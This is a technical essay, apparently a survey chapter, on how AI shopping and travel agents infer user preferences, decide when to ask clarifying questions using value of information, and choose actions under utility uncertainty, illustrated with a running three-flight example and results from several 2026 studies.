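The average covers the situations the person actually meets. The limit is on the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the error itself. The constant c measures how sharply an observed action favours one value of θ over others. The limit holds only if the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least c everywhere.

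Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again at higher values of θ. Travel choices might break this rule. Someone who places little value on time may take a slow, cheap train, and someone who values it more may fly. But someone who values it even more may take the train because they can work on board. Choosing the train is then consistent with two very different values of time, and a small error in the response model could switch the agent's estimate from one to the other.

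Even when the rule holds, c can be tiny. In the logistic model, the curvature from a choice between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. The curvature is nearly zero for easy choices, where p is close to 0 or 1, so the theorem gives almost no protection to an agent that has seen only easy choices.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the error in the inferred preferences shrank steadily as the response model improved. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who misjudged risks or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft. Many crashed because they misjudged gravity. Inferring preferences is easier in these tests than in shopping because each test had only one unknown preference, such as where the person wanted to land. A shopping agent estimates many preferences at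 once, and can mistake a user's misunderstanding of baggage fees for a dislike of an airline.

The type of mistake that the response model assumes also matters. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared an agent that modeled each person's bias correctly with one that always used the logistic model. Using the wrong model did much more harm than the biases did. A shopper who looks only at the headline fare might repeatedly buy tickets that cost more after a bag fee. An agent that assumes the shopper foresaw the fee will conclude that they don't mind paying it. If the agent's model instead accounts for people overlooking such fees, it can still use the headline fares to learn what the shopper wants.

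### Options the user never saw

Interpreting a choice also requires knowing which options the user considered. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

The same mistake can reverse an inference about flights. Suppose a time-pressed traveller's search results show only A and B, and the traveller picks B. If β is 0.05 and the agent knows what the screen displayed, the probability of "saver" correctly falls from 0.7 to 0.22. If the agent assumes that C was also on the list, the probability rises to 0.99, because a time-pressed traveller would almost certainly have taken C. Next time, the agent books A, the worst flight for this user. A smaller β makes the error smaller.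 At 0.01, the probability still rises, but only to 0.77, so the agent books B.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person considered and those the robot assumed. Median regret was zero in all five, so the mistake often didn't change what the robot did. Average regret was at most 0.23 in four of them but 2.06 in the fifth, where the person never considered the best option and did consider others that weren't in the robot's assumed set. The person could then choose the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot would learn the opposite of their real preferences.

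Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the fifth kind of mismatch less likely. This is not always safe, since the agent in the flight example went wrong by adding C to the list. A shopping agent can usually do better by recording which options the user's screen displayed. If the user picks something the agent thought was unavailable, that is a useful warning, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default.

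### When the agent misreads the options

The agent can also misunderstand which options the user is asking about, even if it would rank those options exactly as the user would. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) describes a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization. The AI interprets "economics" too broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

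In this model, the agent turns the real menu S into an interpreted menu I(S), then recommends the option it ranks highest in I(S). The model requires only that if T contains every option in S, then I(T) contains every option in I(S). An observer sees the recommendations but not the interpreted menus, and wants to know whether the agent ranks options as the user does.

The observer can draw a firm conclusion about the agent's preferences only when its recommendation changes as the list of options grows. If the agent recommends B from a short list and A from a longer list that contains the short one, it must have considered both the second time, so it ranks A above B. The observer learns much less from an option the agent never recommends. If an agent never books refundable tickets, it may rank them low, or it may be misreading the listings and never considering those tickets. Kops and Tsakas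 conclude that all of an agent's recommendations can suit the user even though its preferences differ from the user's. The difference might appear only after a software update fixes the misreading.

The observer can recover everything under a stricter condition called double monotonicity. This condition also rules out the reverse mistake, since one interpreted menu can be part of another only if the first real menu is part of the second. The observer can then learn how the agent reads each option from menus with a single item. For example, a developer could offer the agent only a refundable ticket and see what it recommends.

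Even an agent that passes this test can recommend an option that isn't available. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples, the agent has the user's exact ranking of x, y and z but always reads x as y, y as z and z as x. Offered only y and z, it recommends x. To exclude this, they require the agent's choices to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of rational choice. An agent that has once chosen x when y was available must never choose y when x is available.

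The theory assumes that the agent always gives the same recommendation for the same menu, but language models don't always do this. It also assumes that the observer has seen every possible menu, and 20 flights can be combined into more than a million menus. Developers can still use the single-item test, which needs only one query per flight.

### Do a language model's dollar judgments fit together?

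Many agents use a language model as the response model. They give the model the user's description of what they want, ask it how much the user would pay for an item, and fit a utility function to its answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any utility function could fit such answers.

One kind of question, an item query, asked for the most the user would pay for something, such as a particular flight. The other, an offer-pair query, named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent. Answers to the two kinds should agree. If a user would pay at most $300 for a one-stop flight and $400 for a nonstop, then a one-stop at $280 leaves a gain of $20 and a nonstop at $350 leaves $50. The nonstop's price would therefore have to rise by $30 for the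 user to be indifferent.

Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 such questions, 15 times each, with three user descriptions for each of flights, apartments and hotels. They then gave each item the value that made the average answers fit together best. The table shows the typical remaining discrepancy as a percentage of the price. The last column counts the flight comparisons in which answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite flights.

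| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Flight preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 5 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 2 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 0 of 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 4 of 18 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 0 of 18 |

No model's answers fitted a single utility function throughout. The discrepancies for flights were only $8 to $18, but they reversed more preferences than the much larger ones for hotels, which reversed only one in 72 comparisons. The hotels differed by hundreds of dollars a night and by several stars, so even a large error probably seldom changed which one was preferred. The hotel percentages are also not directly comparable with the others, because the hotel fit had only three adjustable values for 23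 average answers, while the flight fit had 19 for 38, and a fit with more adjustable values can match the answers more closely.

Breaking a comparison into small steps increased the error. In a smaller test, the researchers asked models to compare two items directly and then through a chain of intermediate items, and added up the answers along the chain. GPT-OSS 120B's total was off by 8 percent of the price with two steps and by 36 percent with sixteen. Every model did worse with sixteen steps than with two, although the test covered only four chains.

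Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces random noise but not persistent error. Ford and colleagues divide each answer into three parts: the value implied by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy, and random noise. If single answers vary by $30, the average of 15 varies by about $8 and the average of 1,500 by less than $1, but a persistent discrepancy of $20 remains $20 however often the agent asks. An agent that calculates its uncertainty only from the spread of repeated answers will therefore become overconfident. It would do better to treat the discrepancy as the minimum error in its estimate.

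Newer models may be more consistent, but that would not make them accurate. A model that valued every flight at $200 for every user could answer both kinds of question without contradicting itself, and would always recommend the cheapest ticket. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results don't show which kind of question produces answers closer to what people want, or whether people would be more consistent. They advise developers to repeat the test on their own products and, where possible, to check a model's judgments against those of real users.

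### Answers that the stated preferences don't determine

A user who tells an agent "I prefer nonstop flights, and I prefer mornings" has not said whether a nonstop evening flight beats a morning flight with one stop. Either answer is compatible with both statements, so the agent can't deduce the answer from them. Hosseini and colleagues, whose test of bundles is described earlier, also gave their four models incomplete rankings and asked about items that the rankings left out. The prompts asked for an answer only "if known", and the table shows how often the models still gave an answer that the ranking didn't support.

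| Model | Which of two unlisted items is better? (50 / 200 items) | Rank four items, two of them unlisted (50 / 200 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% / 63% | 83% / 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% / 78% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30% / 53% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Each percentage comes from about 30 questions, and GPT-5.2's drop from 57 percent to zero suggests that small details of the task matter a lot. The ranking results are clearer. A user who lists some favourite hotels probably prefers them to the unlisted ones, so ranking the unlisted hotels last is a sensible guess. But the list gives no basis for ordering the unlisted hotels among themselves, and models sometimes ordered them alphabetically.

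Reducing the randomness of the models' answers made no difference for the two models that allowed it. At the lowest setting, neither declined to answer any of 60 unanswerable bundle comparisons. Letting the models write and run code eliminated mistakes caused by long lists, but they built their assumptions into the code and still got every unanswerable bundle comparison wrong. A scoring program that an agent shows its user may therefore contain a hidden guess.

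Some models made the opposite mistake. When the stated preferences formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B sometimes stopped searching before they found it and reported that they couldn't compare A with C. A developer can avoid both mistakes for explicit comparisons by having ordinary software search for a chain. If the software finds one, the agent can use the preference it implies. If not, the agent can still guess, but it should label the guess as an assumption so that a later instruction can easily override it.

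### When the user has no ranking

The traveller choosing between her son's birthday and an old friend's last evening in town has no ranking of the two for the agent to find, and forcing her to choose can make her look inconsistent.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains this mathematically. Suppose that as a mother she values flying home $300 more than staying, and as a friend $300 less. When she chooses, she gives the first valuation a weight w and the second 1 − w, where w averages 0.5 but varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then flies home half the time, and a $10 discount on the flight raises that only to 57 percent. But if she chooses between two tickets home that are identical except that one is $10 cheaper, she takes the cheaper one every time, because it is better by both valuations.

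The paper's formula for the probability that she picks x over y is approximately

Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|))

Here d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y on the two utilities, t is the average weight on the first, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator acts as the noise and grows with the conflict between the two utilities. A response model with one fixed noise level can't describe her choices, because a level high enough to explain the birthday decision also predicts that she will often buy the more expensive of two identical tickets.

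The mistake also affects how much the agent defers to her. The paper proves that an agent that is certain of a user's utility function gains nothing by deferring to a user whose choices look noisy, because it attributes any disagreement to her errors. In 1,000 simulations, an agent that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

To represent "no ranking", the agent can keep the user's utilities separate. Suppose the saver's and the time-pressed traveller's utilities for the three flights are two concerns of a single user. The paper describes two rules for narrowing the list:

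- Keep every option that no other option beats on both utilities. All three flights remain.
- Keep every option that is best on at least one utility. A and C remain, but B drops out.

The first rule seems safer for travel, because many people with two concerns would welcome a compromise. Averaging the utilities with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would select B, as it did when the agent was unsure which kind of traveller it was serving. The weights in that case were the agent's own probabilities, but here they would represent how much of one concern the user would trade for the other, which the user has never said.

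A simpler method uses a single utility and treats two options as unranked if their utilities differ by less than a threshold. This works for a user who can't tell two similar hotel rooms apart, but not for the birthday decision. A threshold of $60, for instance, would also leave her unable to choose the cheaper of two identical tickets if their prices were less than $60 apart.

The agent can learn any of these models only if users can answer "I can't choose between them". Some users will give that answer because they are in a hurry or indifferent, and the agent can check for indifference by asking whether a small discount on one option would settle the choice. The agent also needs more data to estimate several utilities than one, so it will remain uncertain for longer and should leave more decisions to the user.

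Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that if the values of the options don't determine the rational choice, help from an AI doesn't change that. He thinks people facing hard choices like the traveller's can create a reason by committing to one option, and that an AI can help them do so. If the traveller decides to fly home, the agent should record that she chose her son's birthday this time. It should not conclude that she always puts family ahead of friends and book her next trip on that basis.

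## Deciding whether to ask another question

Once an agent has turned its evidence into probabilities, it can act on them or ask the user another question. The answer might prevent a bad booking, but each question takes up the user's time, and a user who has to answer twenty questions about a flight may save no time by delegating the booking. The agent therefore needs to estimate how much an answer would improve its decision.

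### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. To calculate it, the agent first finds the expected utility of the best option given what it knows now. It then goes through the possible answers, updates its probabilities for each, and finds the best option again. The value of a question q is the average result after the answer minus the result without it:

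VOI(q) = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

Here y runs over the possible answers, EU(a | y) is the expected utility of option a after answer y, and each maximum is over the options.

If the agent gives "saver" a probability of 0.7, it books flight B, which has an expected utility of 54. A question that revealed the user's type with certainty would let it book A for savers and C for time-pressed travellers, raising the expected utility to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 160 = 118. The answer is therefore worth 118 − 54 = $64, which equals B's average regret because a perfect answer removes that regret.

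Suppose instead that the answer is right 80 percent of the time for both kinds of traveller:

- The user answers "saver" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The probability of "saver" rises to 0.903, and the agent books A, with an expected utility of 75.8.
- The user answers "time-pressed" with probability 0.38. The probability of "saver" falls to 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.368, and the agent books C, with an expected utility of 101.1.

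The average is 0.62 × 75.8 + 0.38 × 101.1 = 85.4, so the question is worth $31.40.

An agent that starts with a 0.9 probability of "saver" has less to learn. Without asking, it books A, with an expected utility of 75. A perfect answer raises this to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 160 = 106, so it is worth $31. With the 80-percent answer, the agent hears "saver" 74 percent of the time and still books A, with an expected utility of 93.2. It hears "time-pressed" the other 26 percent of the time. This lowers the probability of "saver" to 0.69, which is enough to make the agent switch to B, with an expected utility of 53.8. The average is 83, so the question is worth $8.

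The agent should ask the question whose value exceeds its cost to the user by the most, and act if no question is worth its cost. A question that takes thirty seconds to answer costs 25 cents for a user who values an hour at $30, so any of these four questions would be worth asking about a flight. In a grocery order with stakes a hundred times smaller, the last question would be worth 8 cents, so the agent should place the order without asking.

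### Confidence thresholds

A simpler rule is to keep asking until the agent is, for example, 90 percent sure what kind of user it has. After the answer "saver", the agent in the example is 90.3 percent sure, so it stops. After "time-pressed", it is only 63 percent sure, so it asks again.

The value of information can be higher when the agent is more confident. Suppose the agent could ask a second, independent question whose answer is also right 80 percent of the time. This question is worth about $7.50 after the answer "saver", when the agent is 90 percent sure, but only $2.50 after "time-pressed", when it is 63 percent sure. If a busy user would pay $5 to avoid a question, the agent should ask again in the first case and stop in the second. Booking A for a time-pressed traveller produces a regret of $310, while booking C for a saver produces only $100, and a confidence threshold does not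 account for this difference.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs no probabilities. The agent acts if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. It asks a question when each possible preference can be satisfied but no single action satisfies them all. If nothing can satisfy the request, the agent proposes the smallest change that the user permits. For example, when a user wants a nonstop flight under $200 that lands before noon and none exists, the agent should suggest raising the price limit or landing later, because asking more about the original request won't produce a flight.

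The rule depends on what counts as acceptable. Both kinds of traveller would rather take flight B than stay at home, so an agent could call B acceptable to everyone and book it without asking, even though the answer would be worth up to $64.

### Information gain

Many systems, including GUIDE, choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in entropy. This can favour a question that has no effect on the decision. Suppose none of the three flights includes airport lounge access, and the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the user cares about lounges. A truthful answer about lounges removes one bit of uncertainty, while a perfect answer about money and time removes only 0.88 bits. An agent that maximizes information gain would ask about lounges, which is worth nothing for this booking, instead of about money and time, which is worth $64.

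GUIDE partly avoids this problem because it measures uncertainty about how the user ranks the available options, and lounges don't affect that ranking. It could still ask a question just to learn which of two flights comes second and which comes last.

An influential early system that combined information gain with a language model was OPEN, which Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. OPEN recommends news articles. GPT-4 lists ten features that readers might care about, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate program keeps a set of possible weights for these features. It considers pairs of options with two features each and picks the pair with the highest

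EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y) H(θ | y)

where θ stands for the user's weights and H for entropy. GPT-4 puts this pair into words and invents example articles to go with it. After the user chooses, the program updates the weights.

In the test, about 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices between pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved faster than GPT-4's without the program. The language model also helped, since people did much worse when they had to interpret the program's lists of features themselves. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than OPEN's choices between pairs.

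OPEN did not have to decide whether a question was worth asking, because the experiment fixed how long it could ask questions. It also treated every wrong prediction as equally bad. This is reasonable for headlines, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but not for flights.

Unlike a question's value for a single booking, information gain counts knowledge that may only help with later decisions. An agent may serve the same user for years, and what it learns about lounges today could help it choose a flight next month. A developer can include later decisions in the value of information by adding up the expected benefit across them. If the user books ten similar trips, for example, a question worth 20 cents per trip is worth $2 in total. When developers can't estimate future benefits or put numbers on outcomes, information gain may be a tolerable substitute. Researchers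 still use it for agents that operate software tools, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which notes that without such a signal, language models tend to ask safe, generic questions.

### A language model that prices its own questions

The calculation requires probabilities, possible answers and utilities, and a user's request in plain English supplies none of them directly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate the probabilities. Their agent works as follows:

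1. The model states a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a small set of possible answers.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely a user with each possible preference would be to give each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and states its probabilities again.
5. The agent calculates each question's value, subtracts a fixed cost, and asks the best one if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

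After a real answer, the agent starts again from the first step. The method needs no training and no threshold, but the developer has to set the penalty for asking a question.

Dong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, recommending a flight and shopping from a vague request. In the flight task, the agent sees which of three flights a user chose in each of five rounds, and has to recommend one in the sixth. These are the results for GPT-4.1 when each question costs 0.01:

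| Method | Questions asked | Reward | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ask when the model feels unsure | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 2.82 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Always ask four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Value of information | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The agent earned the same reward as asking four fixed questions, but it asked fewer than half as many. Asking two fixed questions earned only 0.32, so the agent must have asked better questions as well as stopped sooner.

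Dong and colleagues report that the new method equalled or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. They seem to count small shortfalls as ties. In the guessing and diagnosis games with GPT-4.1, for instance, a fixed limit of 20 questions scored 14.40 and the new method scored 14.14. But the new method spares developers the trial and error needed to find the best alternative for each task and each question cost.

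A correct answer in the diagnosis game earned ten times as much as one in the animal guessing game. In one diagnosis, the model was 90 percent confident after nine questions but kept asking because it calculated that another question was worth 0.70, well above the cost of 0.05. Its diagnosis then changed. In one animal game, it stopped at 55 percent confidence because the next question was worth only 0.05.

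### Asking first or waiting for a correction

A user can also correct the agent after it proposes something. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that accounts for such corrections. REVOIR keeps a short, weighted list of written guesses about what the user wants. It simulates how a user with each of these intents would answer a question, revises the weights, and estimates how good its next action would then be. If the user can correct the agent, REVOIR also simulates acting now, receiving a correction and trying again. It asks only if asking has a higher net value than acting now.

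In the flight example, suppose the agent shows the user a booking before paying, and rejecting it costs the user $5 in time and annoyance. If the probability that the user is a saver is 0.7, the agent should propose A. A saver accepts it, and a time-pressed traveller rejects it and gets C. The average value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (160 − 5) = 116.5. Asking a perfect question first gives 118 minus the cost of the question, so asking is better only if it costs less than $1.50. If the user could not reject the booking, the agent would book B unless it could ask the question for less than $64.

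This works only if users notice that a proposal is wrong, which is hard if they can't see the alternatives. For example, a traveller in a hurry who sees only B might accept it without learning that C exists.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how REVOIR behaves when users can correct its answers. They used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. They told REVOIR how many words a user could comfortably read and write per message. With the largest allowance and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. A version that maximized information gain asked about nine questions without corrections and 8.5 with them. With the smallest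 allowance, letting users make corrections slightly raised REVOIR's total of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2.

In a second test, closer to shopping, the agent planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The table shows the share of relevant preferences that the plans satisfied, both for users whose preferences the developers had examples of and for new users.

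| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR without examples of other users | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% |

REVOIR with examples asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model, which asked nearly ten per task. The agent that always asked needed about 22. Roughly half of REVOIR's lead over the fine-tuned model came from the examples, which served as a kind of shared prior. Even the model in the last row, which knew every preference, often failed to carry them out. With that model, better questions could have added at most the remaining seven to ten points.

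Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini ask questions and varied how much it reasoned. As it reasoned more, it asked less often, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers think the model used most of the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and little of it to consider whether the user's intent was clear. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so stronger ones may do better, but developers shouldn't assume that raising the reasoning setting will make an agent check what its user wants.

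Sometimes an agent can avoid asking by giving several possible answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed several actors who had played Santa. When it used more than minimal reasoning, such direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, helped by scoring that didn't penalize length. An agent can likewise show flights A, B and C, but the user then has to choose.

### Errors in the calculation

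Both methods look only one question ahead, which can stop an agent from asking the first of two useful questions. Suppose the agent gives "saver" a probability of 0.97 and can ask two independent questions that are each right 80 percent of the time. One "time-pressed" answer would lower the probability only to 0.89, and the agent would still book A, so the first question appears worthless. Two such answers would lower it to 0.67 and make B the better choice. Together the questions are worth $2.10. They would cost 61 cents on average if each cost 50 cents and the agent asked the second only after a "time-pressed" answer. An agent that plans one question ahead would still not ask the first. It could plan further ahead, but the number of possible conversations it has to consider multiplies with each question.

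Errors in the probabilities the language model supplies can do more damage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a free answer can't lower expected utility when the agent updates its probabilities correctly and has the same options before and after, because it could always ignore the answer. But if an agent starts at a probability of 0.7 and assumes answers are right 80 percent of the time when the true rate is 60 percent, its average utility falls from 54 without the question to 52.8 with it. The agent expected to gain $31.40, and would have gained $4.80 if it had known the true reliability.

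In Dong and colleagues' experiments, models asked too few questions in some tasks and too many in others. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 asked too few when each question cost 0.05. It earned 0.25 after costs, but would have earned 0.28 if it had behaved as it did when questions cost 0.01. In the guessing and diagnosis games, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked too many when each question cost 0.20. It earned −0.96, while an agent that never asked earned 0. A developer can look for such errors by comparing the value an agent predicts for its questions with how much the answers improve its choices.

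Neither method has yet been tested with real users. Programs played the user in the kitchen and ambiguous-question tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read some of the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Tests with such a strict simulator may overstate how much clarification people need. REVOIR kept most of its advantage in another test, where the simulated user answered a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess".

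Real users also get tired of answering questions, but Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A user who stops reading carefully gives less reliable answers, so later questions may be less useful as well as more tiring.

### When several agents need the same person

A user might have one agent booking travel, another comparing laptops and a third planning a party. Even if each agent asks a reasonable number of questions, the total can become unmanageable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one fact it needs to finish. In each period, it can search records such as old emails or do other work, and it can also submit a question. The user is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

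Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If the fact is in the records with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α if it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30 percent at first, 21 percent after one failed search and 4 percent after four, so the agent should eventually stop searching and ask the user.

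An agent that has other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent with nothing else to do searches first and needs the user half the time. An otherwise identical agent with one piece of work left asks immediately, withdraws its question if it finds the answer before the user replies, and needs the user 75 percent of the time. A low number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses its user's attention.

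Which question the user should answer first also depends on the whole set of tasks. Suppose task A is urgent and its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the user should answer A first, for an expected loss of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If there is also a task C that only the user can resolve, answering B first is better (7.36 rather than 7.65), because A's agent will probably find its fact in the meantime, which leaves the user free for C. No score that an agent calculates from its own task alone can produce both orders.

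Wang and colleagues' solution estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of simple rules such as always asking. But a policy that planned each task separately also came within 1.24 percent of the lowest possible cost. Coordination matters more for someone running dozens of agents. With 48 tasks, it reduced the cost by 12 percent compared with separate planning.

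Agents in this model can't act on a guess, even though guessing is often the main alternative to asking. For example, the agent booking flights could choose B without asking when its user is busy. A fuller model would compare the possible harm from this guess with the delay that a question causes elsewhere.

### When to ask during a long task

An answer is less useful once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this usefulness declines in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed information from the instructions for 84 task variants and supplied it at different points while the agents worked. Some tasks lacked part of the goal, such as what to produce, and others lacked an input, such as which data to use. The table covers two of their three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (using software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). It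 shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Agent receives the information | Goal, tools | Input, tools | Goal, code | Input, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

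In the tool tasks, information about the goal lost about three quarters of its value when it arrived 30 percent of the way through the task instead of 10 percent. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions and can leave questions about inputs until as late as halfway. They also write that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in the coding tasks even information that arrived at 90 percent helped. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. In the third set of tasks, which simulates office work, the agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference.

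The advice to settle the goal first suits travel. An agent should find out which city and dates the user has in mind before it compares fares, but it can ask for a frequent-flyer number at checkout. It should ask about any detail that affects a purchase before making that purchase, because learning that the user wanted to travel a day later is of little use once the agent has bought a nonrefundable flight.

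Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions at any point, in 100 sessions per model across seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are probably out of date.

### When people ask

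People face the same choice when they help each other. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only cocktails or only soft drinks, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. When the menu was long, participants chose to ask more often if they didn't know the customer's taste. When it was short, they tended to list everything, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked.

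In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to act or ask after an unclear request. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Having two possible interpretations instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third interpretation did not raise it further. Serious consequences raised it by only about 4 points.

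To explain the first experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues use a model in which the chance of asking rises with the expected regret of the best available action, the same quantity as the $64 in the flight example. The model fitted people's choices better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the effort a full answer requires, but it missed some patterns, such as people's tendency to pick the category mentioned last.

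These participants were in the assistant's position, and the experiments didn't vary how much trouble a question caused. Developers therefore can't use the results to estimate how much users mind being asked, which is the most important input to the value-of-information rule. A developer could estimate this by occasionally letting users choose between answering a question and accepting the agent's best guess, and recording how high the stakes must be before most users answer.

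## Choosing an action while the user's utility is uncertain

An agent sometimes has to act while it is still unsure what its user wants, because no remaining question is useful enough to justify asking or because a fare will expire before the user wakes up. So far, the agent in the flight example has always booked the flight with the highest expected utility. Given the same information, other decision rules can lead it to book a different flight.

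### Four decision rules

Let U be the feasible set, which contains every utility function that the agent still considers possible. The agent can then follow one of these rules:

- Expected utility: choose the option a with the highest Σ P(u) u(a), summed over the utility functions u in U.
- Worst case, also called maximin: choose the option with the highest min u(a), where the minimum is over U.
- Minimax regret: choose the option with the lowest max [max u(b) − u(a)], where the inner maximum is over all options b and the outer one is over U.
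- Tail risk: choose the option with the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is its average utility in the worst fraction α of cases.

Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, define minimax regret this way for a system that knows which utility functions are possible but has no probabilities for them. The formula for CVaR is

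CVaR(a) = max over c of [c − (1/α) Σ P(u) max(c − u(a), 0)]

where the best c is the utility at the edge of the bad tail. For example, if 90 percent of users are savers and α is 20 percent, the bad tail for flight A is half time-pressed travellers at −150 and half savers at 100, so its CVaR is −25. Flight B's is 50 and flight C's is 0.

| Rule | What the agent must know | Flight if 70% are savers | Flight if 90% are savers |
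|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Probabilities, and how much each user gains or loses between options | B | A |
| Worst case | The feasible set, and how well off each option leaves each user | B | B |
| Minimax regret | The feasible set, and how much each user gains or loses between options | C | C |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Probabilities, how well off each option leaves each user, and a cut-off | B | B |

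The worst-case rule leads to B because B is worth at least 40 to either traveller, while A could be worth −150 and C could be worth 0. Minimax regret leads to C because its largest regret is 100, compared with 310 for A and 120 for B.

Maximizing expected utility gives the best average result if the probabilities are right, but it leaves a minority with a large loss, such as the time-pressed travellers when 90 percent of users are savers. The worst-case rule and minimax regret prevent this, but they don't account for how rare the bad case is. If 99 percent of users were savers, A would be worth 97.5 on average, B 59.8 and C 1.6, yet an agent minimizing the largest regret would book C.

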